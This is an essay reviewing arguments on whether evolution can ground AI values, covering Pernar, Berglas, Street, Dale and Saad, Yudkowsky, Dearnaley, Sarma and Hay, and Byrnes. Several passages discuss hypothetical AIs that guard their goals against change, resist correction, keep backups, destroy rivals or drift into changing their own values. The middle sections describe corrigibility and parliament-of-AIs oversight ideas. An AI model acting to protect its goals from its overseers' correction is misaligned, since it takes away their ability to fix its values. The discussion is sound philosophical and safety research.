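Pernar begins his argument with food, which tastes good to us although nothing about the taste is inherently good. Ancestors who enjoyed overeating when they could were more likely to survive the winter, and the rest died out. He writes that selection determined only "what is left", not what was good.

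Pernar extends this to morality with an idea from the cyberneticist Valentin Turchin, who described evolution as a series of steps, each adding a new level of control over an older one. Reflexes came to control movement, for instance, and learning came to control reflexes. Pernar puts beliefs near the top of the series, where they control human thinking. He regards their content as essentially random, because we would believe other things if we had been born in another time or culture. Selection then removes the unfit beliefs, so on his account what anyone calls virtue or vice is just a set of beliefs that has not yet gone extinct.

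If good is what survives selection, an AI should raise its own fitness, since an AI that does not will eventually lose out to one that does. Pernar sees that this is dangerous. An AI told to "do good" could read the instruction as "increase fitness" and turn all available matter into computers to make itself more capable. Telling it to do good *towards humanity* would not help, because it might decide that humanity would be fittest with a solar system full of computers to fend off hostile alien AIs.

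He therefore changes the goal, so that the AI must treat each human as if already maximally fit. On his account, genes and learned ideas together give each of us a model of our best state. We feel joy as we approach that state and suffer as we move away from it, because moving away in similar ways made our ancestors less likely to pass on their genes. The AI would read a person's genes and ideas and build surroundings that suited all of those genes and ideas. With no selection to face, the person would be permanently blissful.

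But a person who no longer faces selection cannot become fitter, and Pernar thinks that knowing this would be a kind of suffering. The AI must not relieve it by creating an illusion of growth, since that would go against what the person would want on reflection. He takes this constraint from Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition. So he considers two ways of letting people grow. In one, they suffer no more than they would have from being unable to grow. In the other, they may suffer any amount in return for much greater growth, as long as they receive at least as much reward.

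At the end of this process, Pernar's AI gradually reintroduces selection until it acts on people at full strength. They want to be as fit as possible, and by then the AI is the fittest thing they know of, so they will choose to merge with it. Pernar concedes that this does not sound appealing, compares it to the Buddhist idea of nirvana and suggests making growth optional.

The goal he finally proposes is milder than the argument for it. The AI should minimize unwanted human suffering and direct unavoidable suffering towards growth. When people choose to suffer to grow, it should give them at least as much joy as suffering in return.

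### What selection did not supply

Pernar points out that we learn what is fit only afterwards. Having a child is evidence of the parents' fitness, but the child's own fitness is still unknown. He says humans may not even be fitter than cockroaches, because a nuclear war could show that tolerating radiation was more useful than having a large brain. This is a problem for an AI whose goal involves directing suffering towards growth, which Pernar defines as an increase in fitness, because it can't know whether someone's fitness has increased until selection has happened. If it relies on a forecast instead, it must specify an environment, since training that would make people fitter after a nuclear war might make them less fit in a crowded city.

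The AI could try to avoid this problem by controlling the environment, but then it would also decide what counts as fit. If it rewards obedience, obedient people will flourish, and their flourishing will not be evidence of whether obedience is good.

"Maximally fit" is also hard to make sense of once selection has stopped. Fitness is relative to rivals, and without selection no trait gives anyone an advantage. In the Price equation, the covariance between any trait and the number of offspring would be zero. Blissful and miserable beings would be equally fit, so fitness can't be the reason for making anyone blissful.

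The more basic problem is changing the goal to survival. If good is what survives, and an AI that turned the solar system into computers would survive better than we would, then that outcome is good. Pernar treats it as a disaster to avoid, and most people would agree, but his definition gives him no reason to. He is relying on a separate judgement that human beings matter even when something fitter could replace them.

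The final goal includes further values of this kind. It distinguishes suffering that people choose from suffering imposed on them, and it requires compensation. Selection does neither, since a gazelle doesn't agree to the chase and receives nothing for it. These are probably the most attractive parts of the proposal, and we could keep them without the theory. The merger shows what happens when fitness is given priority again. Pernar assumes that the guardian AI has meanwhile been raising its own fitness, which he changed the goal to prevent, and the people it was protecting cease to exist as individuals.

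### Is compassion what evolution converges on?

Pernar later defended, on the forum LessWrong, the bolder claim that any sufficiently rational mind will recognise compassion as a value. An agent with a goal must exist long enough to achieve it, so it has a reason to want to exist. If it also wants a principle that everyone could adopt, it must extend this concern to others, and the principle becomes "ensure continued co-existence". Pernar thought that a powerful AI given an uncompassionate goal would see it as irrational and reinterpret it.

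Other members rejected both starting points. An AI that wanted only paperclips would value its existence as a means of making them, and might end up turning its own parts into paperclips. It also would not care whether anyone else could adopt its principles. Pernar based the idea of reinterpretation on the AI researcher Steve Omohundro's argument that advanced AIs would avoid "counterfeit utility", such as tampering with their own measure of success. But a paperclip maker would object to tampering with its counter because it would end up with fewer paperclips, and it would lose nothing it cared about by lacking compassion.

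Pernar cited as evidence of convergence that compassion became central to the teachings of Zoroaster, Buddha, Lao Zi and Jesus, who lived far apart. His critics replied that all four were human. One argued that compassion had evolved only once, in mammals. Another thought norms among dogs, wolves and some birds would be better evidence, and was willing to accept that evolution tends to give social animals something like the beginnings of morality.

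Pernar also quoted Darwin's suggestion in *The Descent of Man* that a tribe whose members were loyal, brave and sympathetic would defeat other tribes. This may help explain why people are kind to their own group, but it is poor support for universal compassion, because the sympathetic tribe in Darwin's example spreads by defeating its neighbours.

The same limitation applies to AI. If many AIs of similar power had to deal with one another for a long time, they might well come to cooperate, but they would not need to include people who could neither help nor threaten them. If one AI quickly overpowered the rest, it would be under no pressure to cooperate with anyone.

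A commenter named Tim proposed testing whether morality is objective by imagining that evolution ran again many times and seeing whether similar moralities appeared. Yudkowsky asked why that should matter to what we ought to do. Tim answered that if evolution does tend towards one morality, a civilisation that was not heading for it might be destroyed or absorbed by others that were. That may be true, but it is a prediction about who would win. Yudkowsky then imagined that nearly every species except ours ended up wanting machines to keep it in permanent bliss. He would call that a sad fact about how aliens evolve, and he saw no reason to call it a fact about morality. Tim replied that it would be a fact about morality in that world, since most creatures there would value such bliss.

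Pernar thought a prediction about who would win was enough to settle the matter. He argued that evolution is a force of nature, so nobody can ignore it forever. An opponent answered that gravity is a force of nature too, and that we should try to reach escape velocity. Pernar replied that resisting evolution is more like hovering a space shuttle at ten kilometres, which works only until the fuel runs out. Even if escape is impossible, it doesn't follow that we should give up early. Doctors are right to treat their patients even though they can't keep anyone alive forever.

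Part of Pernar's case withstands these objections. People whose values lead to their extinction will not go on realising those values, so anyone who cares about the long run has a reason to check whether their way of life can last. Hanson's case for adaptive cultures requires little more than this. But this reasoning makes survival a condition for getting other things we value, which does not make it the standard for judging them.

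### Selection and the orthogonality thesis

Pernar's view conflicts with the philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any goal. Anthony Berglas disputes the thesis in a LessWrong post, *Natural selection defeats the orthogonality thesis*, arguing that every agent ultimately has one goal, to exist. An apple tree makes apples because people look after trees that do, and an AI makes paperclips because its owners would otherwise switch it off. Once people lose control of AI, he thinks, selection will eliminate goals like making paperclips.

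Suppose 1,000 AIs start with equal resources. Each year, 999 of them double their resources and then use 1 per cent of the total on paperclips. An error has removed the remaining AI's goal of making paperclips, so it doubles its resources and uses none. After 688 years it has more resources than all the others combined. If the others used 10 per cent, it would need only 66 years. Berglas compares giving an AI a goal to balancing a pencil on its point. The pencil may stay up for a while, but when something disturbs it, it falls and stays down.

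Berglas does not expect the AIs that survive selection to be compassionate. An AI could copy itself onto its rivals' hardware instead of cooperating with them, and it would have no children to love. He allows that it might want a reputation for honesty among other powerful AIs, but sees little reason for it to be altruistic. Pernar and Berglas both try to infer from natural selection what AIs will value, and they reach nearly opposite conclusions, so a designer who wanted to follow selection would not know which of them to believe.

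In the discussion below the post, several people objected that selection needs time and many varying copies. The first powerful AI would not have gone through such a process, so it could have almost any goal. It would also have a reason to protect that goal. If the goal were to make paperclips, for example, a successor without it would make fewer of them. The AI could keep synchronised backups of its code and destroy competitors while they were still weak. Berglas answered that even a single AI would consist of many competing parts, so a better theorem-proving program, for instance, would replace an older one. But the AI would choose the new program because it served the existing goal, so the replacement need not change that goal.

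Berglas is more convincing when he doubts that goals will stay fixed. An AI may try to preserve its goal and fail, because each version has to predict the behaviour of a more intelligent successor. And if survival requires constant adaptation, fixed values might be a handicap.

The paperclip makers could also have avoided defeat by being patient. An AI that cares about the total number of paperclips ever made, rather than how many it has this year, can put all its resources into growth until it has no rivals left. Until then, it grows as fast as an AI that wants only to exist, so selection removes impatience but not the interest in paperclips. A friendly AI would find it harder to wait, because some people need its protection before the competition is over.

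Some human behaviour is hard to reconcile with Berglas's theory. After billions of years of selection, some people take vows of celibacy or die to save strangers. Berglas replied that such behaviour is rare, and gave dancing as an example of something we do because it attracts mates. One critic pointed out that people can have very broad ideas of what counts as survival. A monk may hope to survive in heaven, and a billionaire may identify so closely with his fortune that he kills himself after losing most of it. If all of this counts as pursuing existence, we can't infer from an AI's pursuit of existence whether it will be kind to us.

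Even if Berglas is right about the long run, he has not refuted the thesis as Bostrom states it, because the thesis is about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, not how long they last. One commenter distinguished between an AI that has some goal for a moment and one that keeps the goal while it improves itself. Arguments about dangerous AI need the second kind, because an AI that wanted paperclips only for a moment would threaten nobody. Goal drift does weaken those arguments, but an AI would only have to keep its goal long enough to do the damage.

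Berglas said in the discussion that he was describing where moral values come from, not telling anyone what to value. He also concluded from this description that moral values are neither objective nor universal. A critic replied that this doesn't follow, because how our moral instincts evolved doesn't settle what people might establish by reasoning about them.

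## If evolution has no authority, why trust the values it gave us?

People who refuse to treat evolution as a standard of good often point to the suffering it causes. But their horror at that suffering also evolved. Ancestors who hated pain, and hated to see their children in pain, left more descendants than those who didn't mind, and would have done so whether or not suffering is really bad. Critics who make this argument therefore have to explain why they trust a judgement that came from a process whose authority they deny.

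Evolutionary debunking arguments turn this challenge into a case against moral beliefs. Dale and Saad illustrate them with an example adapted from philosopher Richard Joyce. You believe baobab trees are native to Australia, then learn someone gave you a pill designed to make you believe it. The belief may still be true (one species does grow wild there), but you no longer have a good reason to hold it. A debunking argument treats natural selection like the pill. It needs one premise about causes, that selection shaped the belief, and one about knowledge, that selection does not track moral truth.

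### The Darwinian dilemma

The best-known argument of this kind is by the philosopher Sharon Street (2006), in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*. She argues against the realist claim that value does not depend on our attitudes.

She starts from what people value. Almost everywhere, people think they have reason to do what helps them survive, that they owe more to their own children than to strangers, and that they should return favours. Hardly anyone thinks a favour is a reason to harm the person who did it. Selection explains the pattern, because creatures with opposite values would have left few descendants. Chimpanzees also seem to feel some pull towards helping those who have groomed or fed them.

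Street argues that selection acted on older, wordless inclinations, such as a bird's urge to feed its chicks, and that these influenced the moral judgements people later put into words. She does not claim that genes fix those judgements. If we had evolved more like lions, whose males often kill cubs they did not father, we would probably think differently about infanticide. She admits that this history is partly speculative, so her conclusion holds only if the history is roughly right.

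A realist has to say whether these evolutionary pressures had anything to do with moral truth. If they did not, our values are like a boat that sets out for Bermuda but goes wherever the wind and tides push it. It might arrive, but only by luck. Since creatures could value a huge number of things, most of our values would probably be wrong.

We can reason about the values evolution gave us, and we have rejected many of them. But we can judge one value only by relying on others. Street argues that if selection distorted them all, we are sorting "contaminated materials with contaminated tools".

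Street considers it poor science to suppose instead that selection favoured ancestors who could recognise moral truths, as it favoured those who could spot predators. That account would explain parental love by saying that parents ought to care for their children and that knowing this helped our ancestors reproduce. Her own explanation is that parents who valued their children looked after them, so more of the children survived. This is simpler, because it doesn't require any moral truths. It is also clearer, because it is hard to see how failing to notice a moral truth would harm an animal the way failing to notice a fire does.

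Her explanation also covers values that many of us now reject, such as the tendency to treat outsiders worse than members of our own group. Ancestors who favored their own group were mostly helping relatives and people likely to help them in return. A realist who thinks outsiders matter just as much can't say that this tendency spread because it reflected a truth about value.

Street concludes that we should give up realism. On her view, selection and other causes gave us our first values, and what is valuable depends on which of them survive when we test them against one another. Breaking a bone is bad because of our attitudes, so it is no coincidence that we evolved to think it bad. She thinks people can still be wrong about value. For example, a man who looks down on outsiders is mistaken if he would stop after enough reflection.

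### How realists reply

Some realists defend tracking. In *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality*, Artiga (2015) argues that the three main objections to tracking fail, so realists can accept a relation between selection and moral truth.

Other realists explain how our evolved beliefs about what is good could be true without claiming that selection favoured them for being true. The philosopher David Enoch suggests that survival is usually good. If so, selection would have given us many true beliefs by favouring those that helped people survive. But "survival is good" is itself the kind of evolved belief that Street wants realists to justify.

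Skarsaune (2011), in *Darwin and moral realism*, responds to the dilemma by considering both possibilities. If pleasure is usually good and pain usually bad, then creatures that evolved to seek one and avoid the other will get many of their values right. If not, our values are mostly wrong, and a realist should admit it. The dilemma doesn't add to the doubts realists already had in either case. This argument provides no new evidence that pain is bad, but someone who already had good reason to believe it may still have that reason after learning about evolution.

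A different reply compares moral knowledge to astrophysics. Understanding stars didn't help our ancestors have more children, but we can understand them because we evolved a general ability to reason. Perhaps the same ability lets us discover moral truths. Street answers that recognising independent moral truths would take a specialised ability, and that such abilities, like sight, don't arise by luck as side effects of something else. Realists can deny that it takes a specialised ability. But astronomers can check their reasoning against what they observe through telescopes, and it is unclear what we could check moral reasoning against.

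Critics also say the argument proves too much. *Epistemic Companions-in-Guilt and Street's Darwinian Dilemma* (2011), a handout from a Harvard philosophy course, sets out the objection that if the dilemma refutes realism about what we ought to do, it also refutes realism about what we ought to believe. The evidence for evolution would then be good evidence only because of our attitudes, which would be strange. Street thinks her argument probably extends this far, so she would not take this as a refutation.

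### Can we debunk some values and keep others?

Joyce and Street offer global arguments, which threaten every moral belief, at least as realists understand such beliefs. A selective argument threatens only some, such as the belief that wrongdoers deserve to suffer or that humans matter more than other animals. Selective arguments would be more useful to someone choosing an AI's values, because they leave some moral beliefs to choose from.

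Henry Sidgwick thought that reason supports both pursuing your own good and giving everyone's good equal weight, and he could not find a reason to prefer either. In 2012 the philosophers Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer argued that evolutionary theory gives us a reason to prefer the second. Natural selection easily explains why people favour themselves and their families. It does not easily explain the belief that a stranger's good matters as much as your own, since anyone who acted on it would give up resources to help unrelated rivals. De Lazari-Radek and Singer concluded that we know this principle through reason, which evolved for other purposes.

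In *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, Kahane (2011) had already doubted that such arguments could be selective. He points out that they assume an objective moral truth for evolution to lead us away from, and anyone who accepts that assumption also has to face the global argument.

Kahane (2014), in *Evolution and impartiality*, applies this to de Lazari-Radek and Singer. Their principle counts everyone's good equally but doesn't specify what that good consists of. As utilitarians, they also need the belief that suffering is bad, and selection explains that belief at least as easily as it explains family loyalty. So their argument can't undermine family loyalty without also undermining the belief that suffering is bad.

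A doctor with one dose of painkiller might have to choose between her brother, who is in mild pain, and a stranger in agony. If her loyalty to her brother doesn't count because it evolved, she should give the dose to the stranger. But if her belief that pain is bad also doesn't count for that reason, she has no reason to give the dose to either of them.

Debunking usually weakens beliefs without destroying them, which partly answers the question. In *Evolution, Utilitarianism, and Normative Uncertainty*, Mogensen and MacAskill (2022) argue that utilitarianism can keep its practical importance if rational people take their moral uncertainty into account. Suppose the doctor thought there was a 60 per cent chance that a morality of family loyalty was right and a 40 per cent chance that impartial concern for welfare was. After reading about evolution, she lowers these to 5 and 10 per cent and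 thinks it 85 per cent likely that nothing matters. If nothing matters, it makes no difference what she does, so she can ignore that possibility when deciding. Impartial concern now has twice the weight of loyalty, although she is less confident in it than before.

The weak point is the remaining 85 per cent, because if some of it went to strange moralities in which pain is good, those moralities would count against giving the painkiller to anyone. The answer also works only if evolution undermines loyalty much more than it undermines concern about suffering, which Kahane disputes.

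### Is suffering an exception?

Someone might say that she knows pain is bad because she has felt it, and that this is nothing like a belief from a pill. Street replies that "pain" could mean two things. It might mean only a sensation. Some patients report that after certain drugs or operations they feel the same sensation as before but no longer mind it. If a drug made a man enjoy the feeling of his broken leg, he would still have reason to let the leg heal, because he needs to walk, but it would be odd to insist that he had a reason to stop the feeling itself. Or "pain" might mean a sensation that the creature minds. Then pain may always be bad, but its badness depends on an attitude, which realists deny.

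Many realists would answer that they never denied this. They think the badness of pain depends on whether it hurts, but not on our judgements about it. A man in agony who had convinced himself that pain was good would still be in agony, and on this view he would be wrong.

Both sides can therefore accept that a creature's suffering is bad for that creature. But the case against evolution also assumes that the caterpillar's suffering should matter to *us*. Natural selection explains our concern for our children's pain much better than it explains our concern for caterpillars. People seem to reach the latter by using reasoning to extend an older sympathy. If Street is right, this concern can still be a genuine value for everyone who would keep it on reflection, but they could not expect it to bind a creature that would never come to share it.

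None of this supports using fitness as the standard of good. If we can't trust our horror of suffering because selection produced it, we also can't trust the feeling that survival is what matters, which selection did at least as much to produce.

### What debunking does to AI alignment

Dale and Saad apply these arguments to the alignment problem, the problem of making AI systems act on the right values. They do not assume the arguments are sound, since even a bad argument could change the values of an AI that found it convincing.

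When we ask which values an AI should have, we assume that such values exist and that we can find them. Global arguments threaten this assumption. If evolution left all our values deeply mistaken with no way to correct them, a designer could not even make a reasonable guess. She might tell the AI to follow the true moral theory, whatever it is, but that decision would also rest on a value judgement. Dale and Saad consider global arguments the least plausible, because it may be more reasonable to reject an argument than to abandon so many beliefs at once. Selective arguments can still leave a gap. If one led us to give up the belief that humans matter more than other beings, designers would need a new view of how much humans matter compared with AIs.

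Antirealism does not fully protect our values from being undermined by facts about how they evolved. Suppose what is right is whatever people would accept after fully informed reflection, and someone believes wasting food is always wrong. If they would drop this belief on learning how it evolved, then facts about evolution count against it even without an independent moral truth.

Even if designers get past these difficulties, debunking arguments still limit which solutions are acceptable. An AI that simply followed human preferences would have to consider these arguments if people wanted their values corrected by good evidence. The arguments also affect whose preferences should count. Suppose people want an AI to ignore the interests of digital minds, and this bias exists only because our ancestors had no digital minds to cooperate with. The case for ignoring those interests would then be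 weak. Even the choice of a voting rule could be in doubt, since our sense of fairness may have evolved because it helped people cooperate.

A technical problem remains, because a capable AI will come across debunking arguments and may change its values in response. Removing the arguments from its training data might not prevent this, since their premises are scattered through enormous amounts of text and the AI could work the arguments out again. It might also notice that the arguments were missing and infer that someone had hidden them because they justified a change in its values. If it first encountered them after release, its values would change when the change was hardest to correct.

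Training the AI to accept every debunking argument would be worse, because many are bad. Training it to accept only good ones might lead it to overgeneralise. If it learned to discount favouritism towards our own species as tribal, it might also discount friendship and family for the same reason. It might also look for arguments for replacing its values with ones that are easier to satisfy.

Dale and Saad find that none of the main training methods solves this by itself:

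| Method | How the AI learns | Difficulty with debunking arguments |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation learning | It copies human behaviour | Experts respond to the arguments in conflicting ways, and there are few examples to copy |
| Inverse reinforcement learning | It infers people's goals from what they do | Even if it infers the right goals, it may abandon them when it meets an argument |
| Reinforcement learning from human feedback | People compare its actions and it learns from their choices | Most people have no training in judging such arguments |
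| Iterated amplification | Copies of the AI divide up a task, and it trains on the combined result | Nobody knows how to divide these philosophical questions into parts that can be solved separately |

They suggest adding corrigibility to each method so that overseers can correct the AI, for instance by training it to ask for approval before any high-stakes action. This may be difficult, because an AI with almost any values has a reason to stop people changing them. They also want the AI to err on the side of changing its values too little, because people can probably fix the mistake later if it ignores a good argument, but accepting a bad one could turn a safe AI into a catastrophic one.

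Dale and Saad propose a parliament of AIs with different outlooks. The members vote, and the parliament acts only if a large share of them agree. The hope is that an argument that misleads one member will not mislead the others, so that a bad argument leads to inaction. The members could also debate and make deals before voting, but Dale and Saad treat this as optional because it could lead to groupthink or collusion.

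They describe a small test using three copies of GPT-4, a language model from 2023. One would reason as a utilitarian, one as a deontologist (who thinks some acts are wrong even when they have the best results) and one as a defender of common-sense morality. The experimenters would give them fabricated evidence that our belief that early death is bad evolved for reasons unconnected to any moral truth. The three copies would then vote on whether to kill a person in return for a slightly larger budget, without knowing that the person does not exist. A single vote against would block the killing.

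How well this works depends on how different the members are. If each of the three independently had a 10 per cent chance of being misled, all three would be misled in one case in a thousand. Three copies of one model might all be misled by the same argument, so the risk could be close to one in ten. Inaction is also not always safe, as Dale and Saad acknowledge, since a car on a motorway can't wait for a vote. And a parliament that does nothing until its members agree will preserve our present values even if they are wrong.

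### Endorsing a value whatever caused it

Yudkowsky answered a version of this question in 2001 by arguing that the origin of a value does not settle whether we should keep it, because we have to judge the origin too, using the rest of our values. A woman who learns that she loves her children because such love helped her ancestors reproduce has not discovered a mistake, and she can go on loving them. If she learns that she distrusts foreigners for a similar reason, she may want to stop, because she approves of the love but not the distrust.

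*Creating Friendly AI* describes how a machine might do this. Its programmers should teach it why they chose its goals. Yudkowsky used the word "shaper" for anything that contributes to a person's goals or to how they choose between them. Suppose someone proposes that an AI should give half weight to the wishes of people whose surnames begin with P. A programmer refuses because she believes in equality. Her belief comes from a tendency to demand a reason before treating anyone differently, which comes from the expectation that everything has a cause. An AI that had learned these deeper shapers could, without further instruction, reject discrimination against people whose surnames begin with Q.

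The AI could also correct its programmers. If they based a rule on a sound principle and a false belief about the world, it would keep the principle, replace the belief and work out a better rule.

People often can't say why something seems wrong to them. An "anchor" marks such a judgement so that the AI will look for its causes by questioning the programmers or studying human psychology. If the programmers' stated argument for a prohibition turned out to be bad, the AI would consider whether they had a good reason that they had failed to put into words, rather than simply drop the prohibition.

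"Causal validity semantics" extends this to the whole AI, including its code. The AI would see itself as the result of a chain of causes and ask where the chain had gone wrong. In Yudkowsky's simplest example, someone who means to type "friendly" types "frqendly". The *q* came from a slip, not the typist's intention, so it should be removed. A badly designed goal system is a larger error of the same kind. The rule is that "effects cannot have greater validity than their causes", so if the programmers had lied to the AI about its purpose, everything that depended on the lie would lose its justification.

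The rule that no effect can be more valid than its causes implies that nothing is valid, because the AI's goals came from its programmers, whose minds came from evolution, which began with chemicals that had no purposes. Yudkowsky replied that the rule is then self-defeating, because it removes any reason for wanting to apply it. He argued that unless there is an objective morality to start from, either invalid causes produced valid effects at some point, or the rule is useful only for correcting definite errors. He admitted to being "slightly shaky" on this part.

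The AI would judge evolution as it judges other causes, approving of some of its results and rejecting others. Yudkowsky thought that selection had led people to argue in terms of fairness and the public good, because such arguments persuade others. He thought it had also made them good at rationalising, which lets them act selfishly anyway. The AI should keep the concern for fairness and reject the rationalising, as people already do when they condemn self-deception. If its designers never gave it the habit of rationalising, it could take fairness more seriously than we do.

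To avoid copying one programmer's quirks, the AI would rely on traits that almost all humans share. Yudkowsky expected selfishness to cancel out, because each person favours someone different, and shared altruism to add up. But this removes only biases that differ from person to person. Nearly all humans favour humans over other animals, so that bias would add up too. The AI could question it only by using another shaper, such as the principle that treating anyone differently requires a reason.

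In a mailing list message, Yudkowsky (2002) imagined an AI asking what it should do if all humans became selfish as they grew more intelligent. The programmer in the dialogue tentatively answers that it should look for its roots further back than the people who built it, respect all six billion humans then alive equally, and perhaps value every future sentient being as well. Yudkowsky added that such an AI could draw on anything in its causal past, which would include evolution. Evolution would still not be an authority, because the AI would be searching its past for a basis for concern about everyone and would have to ignore much of what it found there.

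The programmer also tells the AI to side with its programmers in doubtful cases while it is still less intelligent than they are. If it wrongly agrees with them, someone can probably repair the damage, but wrongly defying them may do permanent damage. Dale and Saad gave a similar reason in 2024 for preferring AIs that change their values too little.

### Is this circular?

We use evolved standards to decide which evolved standards to keep, which is circular. Yudkowsky distinguished circular logic from circular dependency. "Obey the king, because the king says so" is circular logic, and it is worthless because the same argument would equally support obeying the king's brother. In a circular dependency, we test each standard against the others and accept none on its own authority. Some will fail, as favouritism towards our own group does for people who also believe that different treatment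 needs a reason. We can find flaws in our standards by using them, just as people discovered the blind spot in the human eye by using their eyes.

It doesn't follow that the process leads to the truth. Street's remark about contaminated tools doesn't rule that out, since some imperfect tools do produce better ones. Engineers can make flat metal plates by grinding three uneven ones against each other in alternating pairs, because only flat surfaces fit together in every pairing. But many different sets of values might fit together equally well. If lions became intelligent and reflected carefully, they might end up with a consistent morality that permitted killing another male's cubs.

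Whether the circle is a fault depends on what we want from reflection. A realist wants moral truths that both humans and intelligent lions ought to accept, so she needs more than values that fit together, and she still has to answer Street. If someone only wants to know which values she would stand by once she understood where they came from, she can find out by reflecting, though her neighbour may stand by different ones.

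A designer can't avoid circular reasoning by refusing to use evolved standards. She might pick an AI's values at random so that evolution had no influence on them, but she would first have to use her evolved mind to decide that avoiding this influence was worth the risk of a universe full of torture.

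## Should an AI learn what we value from evolutionary psychology?

A designer who accepts that she must rely on evolved standards still has to tell an AI what they are. Roger Dearnaley, who writes about AI alignment, would have the AI learn them from evolutionary psychology, which explains behaviour by natural selection. He treats evolution as evidence of what people value. Other researchers would go further and copy some evolved drives into the AI.

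Dearnaley offers his proposal as an alternative to Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) because nobody knows whether extrapolating people's wishes would lead to one answer, several or none. He would rather start from an established science that describes what people value, explains why they value it and predicts when they will go wrong.

### Values as shared adaptations

*Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology* defines human values as the evolved adaptations that shape which outcomes people prefer. Dearnaley's examples include a liking for flowers, seashores, honesty and temperatures of about 24°C. Some adaptations serve the individual, who might like all the money in the town's bank vaults. Others help people live together, so the same individual accepts that most of the money belongs to other people and expects trouble if he takes it.

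Dearnaley argues that the AI should look after everyone at least roughly equally. He bases this on the sense of fairness, which researchers have documented in several social primates. A fair bargain covers every member of the group, and he thinks that in a world economy the group is the whole human species and, to some extent, its dogs and cats.

These adaptations give only a partial ordering of outcomes. They rank some pairs and leave others unranked, while a utility function would rank every possible outcome. Nearly everyone would rank a flourishing society above human extinction, but people disagree about how to trade individual rights against group cohesion, and humans did not evolve strong feelings about the geography of Jupiter's moons.

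Suppose an AI has to rank three different flourishing societies and extinction. There are 24 possible rankings, and six of them put extinction last. If shared intuitions require only that, an AI with any of those six rankings would count as aligned in Dearnaley's sense, while an AI that preferred a lifeless planet full of paperclips would not.

Dearnaley is comfortable with this looseness because he expects a flexible species to form different societies in different circumstances. He still concludes from it that, because extinction is permanent, the AI should treat human survival as a hard constraint, avoid other choices that people could regret but not reverse, and pursue flourishing within those limits.

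### When an evolved want does harm

Dearnaley thinks evolutionary psychology also supplies a "theory of errors". Human values suited African hunter-gatherers of the middle Stone Age fairly well. They suit farmers less well and city dwellers even less well, because our surroundings have changed faster than we could evolve. This mismatch predicts where our wants are likely to mislead us.

He expects an AI to notice that people's wants no longer fit their surroundings and to ask what to do. People love sugar and fat, and some die of diabetes or heart disease. The AI could let them eat what they like, or it could serve the wants they would have if they had evolved among supermarkets. It could also restore the fit by developing a better version of the appetite-reducing drug Ozempic.

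Dearnaley concedes that evolutionary psychology does not settle the choice between these options, so he looks at what societies already do. When little is at stake, they let people do as they like. When more is at stake, they nag people and print warning labels. Most people approve of warnings about sugar, for example, because they like it but don't want to die. If a desire is seriously harmful and has no easy fix, he wants the AI to discuss with people what they would say if they knew more, thought faster and "also were more evolved".

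Most of that is CEV. When a commenter pointed this out, Dearnaley agreed that he had oversimplified by calling his proposal an alternative. He still thinks evolutionary psychology gives an AI a firmer starting point.

Mismatch alone is a poor test of whether a desire is mistaken. Contraception separates sex from reproduction, so sexual desire often fails to do what it evolved to do, yet few people think couples who use contraception are making a mistake. Jealousy may still do what it evolved to do, but many people would be better off without it. Evolutionary psychology can suggest where an AI should look for mistaken desires, but which desires are mistaken depends on people's other values.

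The phrase "more evolved" adds another risk, because a man perfectly adapted to a world with sperm banks would presumably be desperate to donate. Dearnaley would go only some distance in this direction, but evolution gives the AI no basis for deciding where to stop.

### Starting from mammals

In *Mammalian Value Systems*, Sarma and Hay (2016) look further back, to what humans share with other mammals. They divide human values into mammalian values, human cognition, and several thousand years of social and cultural history. For the mammalian values, they use seven emotional systems listed by the neuroscientist Jaak Panksepp and his co-author Lucy Biven: seeking, rage, fear, lust, care, play, and the panic or grief that a young animal feels when it loses its mother. The circuits for these systems lie mostly beneath the cortex, in brain regions that vary less between species than the cortex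 does.

Sarma and Hay describe an AI that learns what people value by watching them, but must start with some guess about those values. They imagine a household robot that correctly infers that the family pet is nutritious, fails to recognize that the family loves it, and serves it for dinner. A robot that started out expecting mammals to form attachments would need less evidence to avoid this mistake.

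Suppose the pet is a dog, and each thing the robot sees the family do is three times as likely if the dog is a companion as if it is food. If the robot starts from even odds, it needs five observations to become 99 per cent sure that the dog is a companion. If it starts at nine to one in favour, it needs three. If a bad theory leads its designers to start it at nine to one against, it needs seven. The benefit of using evolutionary science therefore depends on whether the science is right.

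Sarma and Hay also hope that some apparent conflicts of value will turn out to be shallow. If one friend wants Indian food for the spice and another wants Italian for the noodles, a Thai restaurant will suit both. Some disputes between cultures may be like this, but when two people both want to be in charge, no third option will satisfy them both.

The proposal is ambiguous about whether an AI should understand human emotions or have them itself. A household robot needs to know that people get angry, but it does not need to get angry, and people would be much less willing to live with one that had its own rage system. Sarma and Hay mostly treat the seven systems as a first guess about human beings, yet they also describe a well-behaved AI as having "mammalian values merged with AI cognition".

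Their paper is conceptual, but it suggests an experiment in which researchers have an AI infer goals from videos of people and from videos of other mammals, then compare the results. In a follow-up, *AI Safety and Reproducibility*, Sarma, Hay and Safron (2017) examined the reliability of the psychology and neuroscience the idea depends on. *Integrative Biological Simulation, Neuropsychology, and AI Safety* (2018) presented a division of this kind as only one possibility. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) took up the approach but warned against copying human motivation exactly, since the right values for an AI may differ from ours.

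### Copying the instincts

Steven Byrnes, who works on AI safety at the research organisation Astera, would build some evolved drives into an AI. He has in mind a future AI that learns roughly as a human brain does, by coming to want whatever has brought it reward. Its programmers would have to write a reward function, the code that determines what counts as rewarding. Our innate drives play a similar role in humans, making pain bad and food good when we are hungry. Some of these drives are social and lead many people to be kind.

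Byrnes does not think a good upbringing could replace the drives. People have tried raising chimpanzees in loving families, and some of those attempts ended in terrible injuries.

In *Social drives 1*, he distinguishes four kinds of social reward. He thinks they all come from one circuit in the hypothalamus and brainstem, and that they depend on whether I see someone as a friend and whether that person is thinking about me:

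| | They are not thinking about me | They are thinking about me |
|---|---|---|
| Friend | Sympathy: I feel good when they are happy and bad when they suffer | Approval: I feel good when they like or admire me |
| Enemy | Schadenfreude: I feel good when they suffer | Provocation: I enjoy picking a fight with them |

In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), Byrnes says he would copy sympathy and approval and leave out the other two drives. The simplest way would be to keep the AI's friend-or-enemy setting permanently at "friend". Such an AI could still stop a bully, out of sympathy for the victim. But people may understand one another's emotions partly by briefly simulating them, so Byrnes suspects that an AI might need a trace of spite, perhaps only during training. Selection produced all four drives, so his preference for sympathy over spite must come from something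 other than selection.

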